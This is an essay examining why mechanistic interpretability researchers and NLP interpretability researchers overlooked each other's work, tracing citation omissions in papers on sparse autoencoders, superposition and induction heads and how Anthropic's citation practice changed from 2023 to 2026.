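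Suppose a model represents base64 by a direction *b* of length 1, and adds a perpendicular direction *d*, also of length 1, when the character is a digit. A letter then has the activation *b*, and a digit has *b* + *d*. A dictionary containing *b* and *d* describes the model correctly, and its sparsity penalty for a digit is 1 + 1 = 2. A dictionary containing *b* and (*b* + *d*)/√2 reconstructs both activations just as well, but it needs only one direction for a digit, so the penalty falls to √2 ≈ 1.41. Training therefore favors the second dictionary. Its first feature is active only for letters, so it has no general feature for base64 even though the model does.

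Dorrell derives a more general condition, that an optimal feature never turns on only while another is active. The digit direction *d* breaks this rule because it never appears without *b*. The derivation adapts results that Gribonval and Schnass published in 2010. Dorrell also used a 2008 reformulation by Francis Bach and co-authors to show that, as a dictionary gets very wide, splitting continues until every separate direction in the data has its own feature. So the tools to explain the 2023 puzzle had existed in the dictionary-learning literature for more than a decade, although nobody in that field had a reason to apply them to language models. Dorrell also tested the conditions on real sparse autoencoders, which met them on text like their training data and increasingly failed to meet them on less similar text.

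The manifolds that Davidson wrote about also matter for this method. A sparse autoencoder represents concepts as straight directions, but the days of the week form a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how the method handles such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B, where days, colours, ages and temperatures lie on curves or surfaces. A few features could together span the space that contains the whole shape, or each feature could cover one part of it. The autoencoders mixed the two solutions, producing many overlapping features that were hard to interpret individually.

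Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains several disappointing results, including the weak steering. Strengthening one feature pushes the activations off the curve, into a region the model rarely uses. When the researchers instead moved the activations from the average position for "Wednesday" towards the one for "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly. They cite work on manifolds from neuroscience and from machine learning going back to 2000, the sort of reading Davidson had recommended to save people some steps. The explanation is plausible, but moving between two weekdays is much easier than the AxBench task, in which the model has to work an arbitrary concept into a fluent answer.

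## Why earlier work went uncited

Saphra and Wiegreffe call the split between the two communities a historical accident. They say the circuits researchers started a movement in computer vision, where its aims were new, then took it into language modelling without engaging the people already pursuing similar aims there. Other possible explanations are that the groups published in separate places, that newcomers had read little, or that the two groups had different goals. Several of these could be true at once, but each would leave a different pattern of missing references, so one can check them against the known omissions.

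### From vision to language

Around 2020, many machine learning researchers treated image classification as the standard problem and language as a special application. Saphra (2021), in *Against Monodomainism*, supported this claim by searching the papers from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of these, 541 cited CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and 169 cited ACL or one of its sister conferences. Saphra also found 264 papers that mentioned MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and only 16 that mentioned either of two standard text collections.

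The count is rough because Saphra used Google Scholar, did not adjust for how many papers each field publishes, and did not single out work on interpretability. Still, the count makes it plausible that someone training in machine learning at the time could know vision well and seldom come across an ACL paper.

The name "mechanistic interpretability" also came out of this setting. In a post that Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint, Chris Olah recalls a senior colleague at Google Brain telling him that "all interpretability is bullshit", because saliency maps had turned the colleague against the whole subject. Olah wanted a name that would get such sceptics to reconsider. NLP researchers had less need to set their work apart from saliency maps. They sometimes borrowed the technique from vision, but relied mainly on probes, attention maps and the study of neurons.

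If the move from vision to language caused the missing citations, most of them should be to work on language, and the omissions should begin in 2021, when the circuits group changed subject. The copy models and Arora's work on word senses fit this well, but disentanglement research doesn't, because much of it is about images and *Zoom In* left it out in 2020, when the group still worked on vision. The group's first paper on transformers, in 2021, discussed NLP studies of attention heads at some length, so "without engaging" is too strong.

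The explanation also covers only some of the people involved. *Representation Engineering* and causal scrubbing came from researchers who had not moved to language from the Circuits thread. In the discussion of Casper's 2023 post, one reader reported the same neglect of outside literature in safety research on value learning, a field that tries to get AI systems to infer what people want and that was not founded by vision researchers.

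### Forums, workshops and preprints

Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, MI researchers shared most of their results on blogs and forums, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. This is a good explanation for why NLP researchers missed MI work, but a much weaker one for why MI researchers missed NLP work, since anyone could read the NLP papers online and cite them in a forum post.

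Researchers who publish at the same venue do not always cite each other. In *One Venue, Two Conferences*, Saphra (2022) built a citation graph for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and found that American and Chinese institutions cited papers from each other's regions substantially less than papers from their own.

Venues probably mattered more because of refereeing. ACL warns authors in its citation policy that failing to cite relevant work may affect how referees judge a paper, and it asks referees to point out missing citations. A referee who had worked on summarisation would probably have recognised an induction head as a kind of copy mechanism. Forum readers can also point out missing citations after publication, as they did for causal scrubbing, but the citations are then added only if the authors go back and revise.

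Saphra and Wiegreffe add that some members of the safety community argued against publishing at all, for fear of helping to build dangerous AI. The post they cite, Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), is milder and concluded that there was no general answer. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended showing risky findings to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely, and thought mechanistic interpretability especially well suited to academic venues. They were worried that two papers on making models more capable had named the induction-heads work as a core motivation. They also included the opinion of Neel Nanda, who was "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis". Another forum post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, argued that there were reasons to keep even interpretability research closed, but left open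 whether they outweighed the reasons to publish. Secrecy would explain unpublished work better than missing citations, because researchers who keep their own results private can still cite other people's.

ACL's preprint rule may also have kept the groups apart. Starting in 2018, ACL barred authors from posting a paper under their own names from one month before the submission deadline until the decision. The rule covered any unrefereed paper posted online, which would include a forum post. Authors could post earlier, but had to declare the preprint and avoid publicising it during review. ACL dropped the restriction for its 15 February 2024 deadline.

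In a 2023 tweet that Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint, Michael Saxon complained that many people who study language models do not engage with the ACL literature. He blamed policies that disadvantaged early-career researchers by limiting their preprints. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that these limits discouraged mechanistic interpretability researchers from submitting to ACL venues.

Some evidence suggests that the rule changed what authors did. *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) examined about 47,000 papers from ACL venues and found that the share with a preprint online before the submission deadline rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 39.3% in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025. Preprinting was already becoming more common, so the rule's removal may not account for the whole increase.

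But the rule delayed papers by only months, so it cannot explain why people writing in 2022 missed papers from 2016, or why Zou's team missed one from 2018. At most, it kept mechanistic interpretability researchers away from conferences where they would have met people who knew those papers.

### What newcomers read

Perhaps researchers did not know the earlier literature. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular MI guides and tutorials often begin their account of language models in 2021 or 2022. Somebody who starts there will not learn about the continuous cache, Arora's atoms of discourse or the early arguments about probes. Many newcomers also lacked other training that would have covered this work, because they came from outside NLP or from outside machine learning entirely. Since 2021, a mentoring programme called MATS has been one of their main routes into the field.

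Casper reported that people in the safety community told juniors to start projects rather than read, which also suggests that some researchers didn't know the earlier work. He gave no names or numbers, so it is unclear how common the advice was. Such advice is ordinary in a young field, and it does harm only if nobody senior has done the reading.

The guides can't explain the gaps in the field's founding papers. *Zoom In*, the two papers on induction heads and *Toy Models of Superposition* were written before there was an MI guide to learn from, so the guides can only have passed on gaps that already existed. A newcomer who trusted Nanda's 2022 guide on the origin of activation patching, for example, would repeat its mistake without having been careless.

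The founders also knew some related fields better than others. The team could consult an expert in compressed sensing, and *Toy Models* covered that subject well, although it is further from language models than word vectors are. They missed the work on word senses until readers told them about it. This suggests that their citations depended a good deal on whom they happened to talk to.

Authors who didn't know of a paper should be willing to cite it once someone mentions it. The *Toy Models* team and Zou's team both later added references that critics or readers had said were missing. This is only weak evidence that they hadn't known of the papers, because authors who had knowingly left them out might also add them after public criticism.

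### A different aim

MI researchers could reply that they had a different goal. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Olah's description of his goal as understanding how a network's weights "map to algorithms". Most NLP work at the time asked instead what information a model's activations contain, or which parts of the model matter for a task. On this view, a paper on probing was not a precedent for the circuits work, because it did not try to explain the algorithm the network runs.

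This defence works best for induction heads, because Grave's team had designed their copying rule and had no trained mechanism to explain.

This explanation fails for causal scrubbing, because Geiger's team had the same aim as the Redwood researchers. It also fails for much of the work from 2023, since representation engineering and sparse autoencoders both start from activations, as probing does, and neither requires analyzing the weights. NLP researchers had not ignored mechanisms, either. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that Belinkov's 2018 doctoral thesis already used the word for how a model implements an algorithm internally.

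By 2022 the boundary was hard to state in technical terms. Nanda's remark that MI "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste is a vague definition, but it may help explain the missing references. People who think another group has poor research taste will expect to learn little from its work and read less of it. Casper had heard dismissive talk of "traditional interpretability", which fits this explanation, although this is again one person's report.

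Even where the aims did differ, a paper should still describe the earlier work, though it can do so briefly, as Turner's team did with earlier steering vectors.

### Different words for similar things

Researchers find earlier work largely by keyword search, and the two communities used different words. For their survey of the field, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a large index of scientific publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" in April 2025 and got 24 papers. The search missed relevant work that did not use the phrase, as well as everything on blogs and forums, which the index does not cover. The same search in PubMed, a medical index, returned mostly papers about medicine.

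If differences in vocabulary were the main cause, authors would miss precedents that use different terms and find those that use the same ones. The copy models fit this pattern, since a search for "attention head" or "in-context learning" would not have led to papers about caches and pointers. Smolensky's paper, which uses the terms "roles" and "fillers", also fits.

Differences in vocabulary do not explain three other cases. *Toy Models* did not cite the papers by Arora's team or by Kleyko and colleagues, although both used the word "superposition". It did cite work on compressed sensing generously, even though that field has its own vocabulary.

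### How much other researchers overlook

Researchers in neighbouring fields also cite few older papers, so none of this shows that MI researchers were unusually careless. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined about 71,500 NLP papers. Around 62% of the works they cited were from the preceding five years, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. The median age of references rose from 1990 to 2014, then began to fall.

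*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) compared about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields and found that NLP is not the only field that tends to cite recent work over older work.

| Field | Mean age of references in 2013 | Mean age of references in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| NLP | 10.9 years | 6.2 years |
| Computer vision | 9.5 years | 5.9 years |
| Machine learning | 10.9 years | 7.6 years |

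In mathematics and much of physics, by contrast, references got older over the same period. Nguyen and Eger think knowledge goes out of date sooner in the AI fields because they move fast. In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) doubt that growth in the number of papers is the cause. They found that the age of NLP references had fallen 12.8% from its peak, and still 10.4% after they adjusted for that growth. But the number of papers is only a stand-in for how quickly results become obsolete, so the adjustment does not rule out Nguyen and Eger's explanation.

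The age of the literature helps to explain why nobody cited the connectionists, but not why MI researchers missed their closest precedents in NLP. When *Toy Models* appeared in 2022, the work of Hinton and Smolensky was more than thirty years old, and few papers in any of these fields cite much from that far back. Arora's paper and the continuous cache were then six years old, about the average age of a reference in NLP or vision. Subramani's paper on steering vectors was just over a year old when Zou's team overlooked it.

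The average age of cited papers is a limited measure, though, because any bibliography rightly omits most papers from any given year. It would be more useful to know how often authors miss the closest precedent for their own result. Wahle and colleagues explain that nobody has this figure because someone would have to judge, paper by paper, which older work was relevant, and experts would disagree.

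NLP researchers also cite few papers from other fields. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, found that 81.8% of the citations in NLP papers go to computer science, 7.6% to linguistics and 2.6% to psychology. They summarised the spread with an index,

1 − Σ p²

where *p* is the share of citations that go to each field. The index is roughly the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields. If 80% went to one field and 20% to another, it would be 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. For NLP it fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, while most other fields did not become narrower in this way.

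Psychologists produced much of the connectionist work that MI researchers missed, and NLP papers cite psychology less than the average field does. NLP critics are therefore in a weak position to accuse others of general insularity. This doesn't weaken their specific complaints about probing and steering, which concern papers from NLP itself.

The most detailed citation analysis of interpretability research is *From Insights to Actions*, in which Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a graph of 185,384 papers around two NLP conferences. They found that most citations of interpretability papers come from people working on other topics. Researchers cited the most influential of these papers mostly for background and least often to compare results. Belinkov's complaint that Zou's team failed to "engage" therefore often applies to NLP researchers' use of interpretability work as well.

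The graph cannot show how often the two communities cite each other. Mosbach and colleagues started from conference papers and acknowledge that they may have missed influential work on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Anthropic's website. They also left out the BlackboxNLP workshop. Nobody seems to have published a count of citations between MI and NLP interpretability, so every claim about how much either side neglects the other, including Saphra and Wiegreffe's, rests on examples.

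### What NLP researchers missed

NLP researchers also neglected MI work, at least at first, because many did not know about the forums. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that MI researchers may have taken this absence for lack of interest. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also describe NLP researchers as mostly unaware, but their account draws on Saphra and Wiegreffe's history, so it is not independent confirmation.

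Researchers did take up some work published on forums. In 2020, the pseudonymous LessWrong author nostalgebraist published the logit lens, which converts a model's activations at a middle layer into word predictions, as though that layer were the last. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that researchers quickly adopted it for many kinds of transformer. Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people, mostly NLP researchers, and some mentioned forum and blog posts when asked what had influenced their work. Mosbach and colleagues also give their own examples of influential ideas, including the "residual stream", a term from Anthropic's 2021 paper.

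Overlooking a refereed paper is harder to excuse than overlooking unpublished work. ACL expects authors to credit relevant work however it was presented, but its policy excuses them for not knowing all unpublished work, especially if it is recent or not widely cited. It makes no such exception for refereed papers. This distinction suits people who publish in refereed venues, but it also reflects a practical difference, since a stranger can search a conference's proceedings but not a private chat channel or an invitation-only workshop.

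By 2023, NLP researchers were trying to engage with MI researchers. Belinkov responded publicly to the suggestion that the NLP community did not care about MI, saying "We are interested!" and inviting submissions to BlackboxNLP and the main conferences. In a 2024 talk, Saphra and Wiegreffe said that MI researchers still rarely came to these venues despite such outreach.

No one appears to have compiled a list of forum results that NLP papers later repeated without credit. There may be few such cases, or forum writers may have had less reason to look for them, because credit in academic papers mattered less to their careers.

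### Which cause fits which case

According to Wahle and colleagues, authors may fail to cite relevant work because they left it out deliberately, forgot it, or never knew about it. Only the Redwood researchers have publicly said that they knew the earlier work and forgot to cite it. For the other omissions, the most likely cause has to be inferred from what the authors did cite, whom they thanked, and what they changed later.

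| Omission | Likeliest cause | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement papers, in *Zoom In* | The authors knew of the field but cited none of its papers | They have not said why |
| Copy and cache models, in the induction-head papers | Different vocabulary and a different purpose | No author has said whether they knew these models |
| Arora's word senses, in *Toy Models* | Oversight, as the authors later said | Gabriel Goh, who commented on the draft, had built on Arora's idea |
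| Hinton and Smolensky, in *Toy Models* | The age of the work and its distance from the authors' field | Olah's group knew it was short of knowledge about connectionism, at least by 2023 |
| Causal abstraction, in the causal scrubbing post | The authors forgot to cite it | The explanation comes from one member of the team |
| Early activation patching, in Nanda's guide | Reliance on a recent paper for the method's origin | That paper cited one of the earlier ones |
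| Probing and steering, in *Representation Engineering* | Patchy knowledge of the NLP literature | The first version cited some closely related NLP work |

Saphra and Wiegreffe's account is most convincing for the third row and, to a lesser extent, the second, where researchers trained in vision missed well-known work on language. Even there, their background doesn't fully explain the omissions. The same researchers found other NLP papers when they looked for earlier studies of attention heads, so what they thought they were looking for also mattered.

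Deliberate concealment is the least supported explanation. Authors who wanted to conceal earlier work would hide the precedents that most threatened their claims, but several teams disclosed them, including Bricken's, Cunningham's and, in its revision, the *Toy Models* team. Better evidence on all these cases would have to come from the authors themselves, for example from early drafts or interviews about what they had read, and nobody seems to have collected it.

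## How citation practice changed, 2023–2026

Nobody has collected the authors' accounts, but their later papers show which prior work they credited after the complaints began. Anthropic's interpretability team is the easiest group to follow, because it published long papers on features in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) named five teams that had looked for hidden structure in word embeddings. These included Arora's, which the first version of *Toy Models* had left out a year earlier, and Faruqui's and Subramanian's, which had worked on sparse word vectors. The paper also named Yun for work on transformers, and credited Lee Sharkey and co-authors with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still treating them as one option among several.

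*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) states that splitting activations into a weighted sum of directions "is not new", and that finding a sparse sum of this kind is the classic problem of dictionary learning. The researchers tried several classic methods but chose a simpler one, a sparse autoencoder, for two reasons. It can handle billions of activations, and its weakness is useful because a more powerful search might find features in the activations that the model itself could never extract. This explanation is closer to the engagement Belinkov had asked for than a list of names would be, because readers learn why an older method might mislead them.

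As a control, Bricken's team also trained a sparse autoencoder on a transformer with random weights, much as Zhang and Bowman had done with probes in NLP. In one test, the language model Claude read a description of a feature and judged whether particular tokens were likely to come next when the feature was active. Guessing scores 50%. The median score was 74% for features from the trained transformer, 53% for single neurons and 50% for features from the one with random weights.

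In another test, Claude used the description to predict where a feature would be active, and the random transformer's features had the higher median score. Many of them responded to only one token, which makes a feature easy to describe. A feature can therefore score well even if the model has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this fits the idea that dictionary learning picks up features of the dataset rather than of the model, though they put the result in an appendix.

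They partly answered Casper's claim that disentanglement and superposition were the same subject by noting that the two differ in the number of features. They also explained why training can produce a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Suppose a single on-off neuron has to help predict the next token, and exactly one of four equally common features is present, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the correct token is fully determined in a quarter of cases and is one of three equally likely tokens in the rest, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, there are always two equally likely tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

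Cunningham's team, working on the same method that autumn, cited less prior work than Bricken's. When they presented their paper in the Alignment Forum post *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, a reader remarked that the paper seemed to have no related-work section and that most citations in its introduction were to other safety teams. One author replied that they had searched the literature a fair bit, "though maybe not enough", and had found little beyond Yun's work. They had searched for ways of decomposing a model's activations. Bricken's list of prior work came out within weeks and was longer mainly because it included work on word embeddings.

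### *Scaling Monosemanticity* and its sources

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues wrote that the modern notion of superposition can be found in early work on embeddings by Arora's team and by Gabriel Goh. They added that many earlier papers on dictionary learning had anticipated current thinking about superposition, "despite often using different language to describe it". The acknowledgement is generous, but the two closest precedents, Arora's and Yun's, did use the word "superposition".

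The table shows which of the older works Anthropic's team credited. It covers the names and methods in the related-work text for 2023 and 2025, and the whole reference list for 2024.

| | Arora's word senses | Smolensky | Sparse word vectors | Yun's transformer dictionary | Causal work by Vig or Geiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
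| Anthropic's circuit-tracing methods, 2025 | No | No | No | No | Discusses their methods |

Smolensky goes uncredited throughout. In 2023 and 2024 the team referred readers to the related-work section of *Toy Models* for neural coding and vector symbolic architectures, but that section does not credit him either, so relying on it repeated the omission.

The 2024 list has two more omissions. Templeton and colleagues cite two papers on attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, but neither of the 2020 papers that had used activation patching itself. They trace steering to arithmetic on the inputs of image generators and cite both Turner's and Zou's work, but, like Zou's team, they do not cite Subramani's 2022 paper on steering vectors.

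The reference list may not be exactly what readers saw in 2024. Anthropic posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026 under its original date, 21 May 2024, but one entry, for a paper by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, is dated 2025. Somebody must have edited the list in between. Replacing a preprint with its published version is routine, so this doesn't suggest that the team added predecessors later.

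Templeton's team also compared their features with an older method on a few concepts. They took the examples they had used to find each feature and subtracted the model's activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. They couldn't interpret the resulting directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended, even where the features had worked. The team cautioned that the result applied only when there are very few examples. The Stanford team's larger comparison later showed that this caution was justified.

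### What one bibliography shows

The 2024 list has 77 entries. Eleven are LessWrong posts, and ten come from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site. Only two are listed under an ACL journal or conference, although some of the preprints, including Faruqui's, also appeared at ACL conferences. Four of the 75 dated entries (about 5%) are more than ten years old, compared with about 17% of the works cited in the NLP papers that Singh and colleagues examined.

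These figures come from a single paper. Most of the work on sparse autoencoders for transformers was less than a year old in May 2024, so one would expect a recent bibliography. Citing so many forum posts also had a benefit, since Templeton's team credited people who had published informally, which many academic authors do not do.

Three of the NLP researchers who had complained on Twitter co-wrote papers in the list. Ravfogel had worked on a method for erasing concepts from a model, Andreas on automatic descriptions of neurons, and Belinkov, with Samuel Marks, David Bau and others, on circuits made of sparse features. So by 2024 Belinkov was using the MI community's new method, and Anthropic was citing him for it. But the list omits his survey of probing and the early NLP papers on what a probe's accuracy means.

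### Circuit tracing in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic's team turned from finding features to tracing how features affect one another on a particular prompt. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers that used sparse features, then graphed the connections that led to an answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin".

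The team again referred readers to its earlier papers for the foundations of the subject, which explains most of the last row of the table. They discussed causal methods much more fully than before. They listed causal mediation analysis, which Vig's team had used to study gender bias, among the most common ways to test a hypothesis about a circuit. They also compared their substitute model with causal abstraction, the subject of Geiger's theory. They explained that both replace an opaque network with a readable one, but that the earlier methods typically need someone to specify a task in advance. They credited NLP researchers with a long line of "Bertology", a nickname for studies of BERT and similar models.

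They thanked Belinkov and Yoshua Bengio, among others, for reviewing an early version. Anthropic had also sought outside comments in 2023, and had published Neel Nanda's replication of *Towards Monosemanticity*. But Nanda came from the mechanistic interpretability community, and someone with Belinkov's background is more likely to notice a missing NLP paper.

The 2025 text cites more history, but it gets the origin of sparse dictionary learning wrong. It states that neuroscientists developed the method to analyse recordings of neurons. As Templeton's team had explained in 2024, the method began as a model of how neurons in the brain might represent natural images, which is a different problem.

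The team also borrowed a term from biology. In the Dallas example, the Dallas features raise the probability of "Austin" both directly and through Texas. The researchers called this a "coherent feedforward loop", a pattern that the biologist Uri Alon had described in living cells. Biologists count such patterns and check whether they occur more often than in randomly rewired networks, because any dense network contains some loops by chance. Anthropic's team reported the pattern as an informal observation and did not run this test.

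### Joint papers and venues

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in the refereed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025, has authors from several sides of the dispute. They include Stephen Casper, who had accused the safety community of renaming old ideas, and Atticus Geiger, whose work the Redwood researchers had forgotten to cite. Others are academics, such as David Bau and Mor Geva, or come from the MATS mentoring programme and the start-up Goodfire. Authors who have read different literatures can catch each other's omissions before publication, which is more reliable than waiting for readers to point them out.

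Geiger's theory makes it easier for NLP and safety researchers to find each other's work. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe many methods in the common language of causal abstraction, including activation patching, causal mediation analysis, causal scrubbing, concept erasure, sparse autoencoders and steering. Several of these come from NLP and others from the safety community. A researcher who knows only one of the names can use these descriptions to find other methods that intervene on the same parts of a model, even if a keyword search would not connect them.

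NLP researchers have in turn taken up the MI name. In 2026, the ACL's journal *Computational Linguistics* published a survey that defines MI as extracting causal graphs of how a language model produces its output. The survey begins with causal mediation analysis and sorts studies by the part of the model they intervene on, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction. Under this definition, the 2020 work by Vig's team is an early example of MI rather than an outside precedent. This is fair to Vig, but it makes it harder to say what the founders of MI overlooked, because some of that work now counts as MI.

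BlackboxNLP also shows signs of contact. The 2025 workshop included a paper on feature circuits that two of its authors had completed through Anthropic's fellowship programme. It mentions subject-verb agreement as one use of such circuits, the same grammatical problem that Giulianelli's prize-winning paper had addressed at the first workshop in 2018. One paper cannot show that MI researchers now come to such venues more often than Saphra and Wiegreffe reported in 2024. Counting each year's workshop authors by background would provide much better evidence.

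The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces discussion of neurons with mixed responses back to 1960s neuroscience, and notes that Geoffrey Hinton was discussing possible causes in artificial networks by the early 1980s. The revised *Toy Models* begins its history of superposition in artificial networks much later, in the 2010s.

### Older theory put to use

A year after an anonymous critic advised Anthropic to make better use of compressed sensing and frames, Templeton and colleagues described superposition as "arguably just taking these ideas seriously in the context of neural representations". This was a substantial concession, but none of their 77 references is a work on frames, and they used no results from that field. Two later papers come closer to doing what the critic advised.

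*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) combines several bodies of theory in an argument with three steps:

1. Identifiability theory, which studies when data can reveal the hidden factors behind them, implies that the overall mapping from interpretable features to a network's activations must be linear.
2. Compressed sensing shows that sparse coding can then recover the features, even though there are more of them than dimensions.
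3. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers need a substitute measure of whether the recovered ones are interpretable.

The second step recovers the features only "up to permutations", meaning that their order is arbitrary. Sparse coding might list the direction for French text as number 17 in one run and number 902 in another. The measure in the third step therefore has to ignore the order.

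The first step gives a reason to think that features are directions, which the circuits papers had mostly assumed. The theorem holds only under its assumptions. Francesco Locatello's 2019 result on disentanglement belongs to the same kind of theory and shows how much depends on those assumptions.

The 2025 paper cites Tim van Gelder, Arora and *Toy Models* together for the idea of several features combined in a shared space. Van Gelder's definition of distributed representation is a good source for the shared space, but not for having more features than dimensions, which the paper adds as a separate condition.

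*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) uses older mathematics to prove limits. Suppose each feature has one direction for storing it and another for reading it. Row *i*, column *j* of a table gives the value read for feature *i* when only feature *j* is present, with a value of 1. Perfect reading would give ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. But if the features share *d* dimensions, the table has at most *d* independent rows, so with more than *d* features, a table with ones on the diagonal must have some nonzero entries elsewhere.

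A simple calculation shows what this costs. If there are *n* features and no unwanted entry is larger than ε, then

d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ε²)

Storing 1,000 features with interference of at most 0.1 requires at least 91 dimensions. Halving the permitted interference to 0.05 raises the minimum to 286. When each feature uses the same direction for storing and reading, this limit is the Welch bound, a standard tool in the study of frames. For three features in two dimensions, the minimum interference is 0.5. Three directions 120 degrees apart, the triangle that Elhage's toy model had learned, achieve this minimum. Someone who knew the bound in 2022 could have immediately said that no other arrangement of three directions in a plane does better on this measure.

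For interference of 0.1, the simple formula never requires more than 100 dimensions, so it is of little use for very large numbers of features. The 2026 proof uses a stronger result that Noga Alon published in 2003, in which the required number of dimensions keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of features. It combines this with Turán's theorem, which limits how many links a network can have if no group of a given size is fully linked. The paper also extends its results to readers with a bias and an activation function, which the toy model also had. It traces the observation that features are linear to work on word embeddings, citing Mikolov and Arora.

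Both papers use the older theory to derive results, which helps readers more than another citation would. They aren't evidence that the 2023 advice had any influence, since Elhage's team had already applied a bound from compressed sensing in 2022.

### Whether the complaints caused the change

Anthropic's references improved while the complaints were multiplying, but the dates suggest that the improvement was not simply a response to NLP researchers. *Towards Monosemanticity*, dated 4 October 2023, refers readers to *Toy Models* for frames and vector symbolic architectures. Both subjects appear in the revised version of *Toy Models*, in a list of connections that readers had pointed out. The revision was therefore probably online by then, unless somebody also edited *Towards Monosemanticity* later. Belinkov's complaint was about *Representation Engineering*, which appeared that same month,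 so the complaint very likely came too late to prompt the revision.

Casper's post of February 2023 is a better candidate. In it, he named Arora's work as a precedent and complained that the circuits researchers neglected disentanglement. Eight months later, Bricken and colleagues discussed disentanglement at some length and referred readers to a survey that Casper had co-written with Räuker and others, and to which he had also pointed his critics. This seems to be the most direct effect that any of the complaints had on Anthropic's references. However, Casper had also discussed the subject with Olah, so the team may have learned of the survey without the post.

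The team thanked Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan, not Casper, for pointing out references missing from *Toy Models*. Bricken was later the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, so that paper's better list of predecessors may owe more to who wrote it than to anything said on Twitter or the Alignment Forum.

The topic also became easier to research. A search for sparse coding or dictionary learning in neural networks will turn up the papers on word vectors, because they use the same terms and often the same equation. Induction heads and the continuous cache are described in different terms, so a team that cites prior work on sparse autoencoders well may still miss the closest precedent for the next mechanism it discovers.

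Critics have also continued to find fault. The most telling criticism in 2025 came from experiments in which the Stanford team and Kantamneni's group compared sparse autoencoders with simple baselines. Anthropic's circuit-tracing team responded to this kind of criticism within months, listing poor performance at classification and steering among the known limitations of sparse autoencoders. Experimental results are harder to ignore than complaints about a bibliography, and readers can check whether the reply addresses them.
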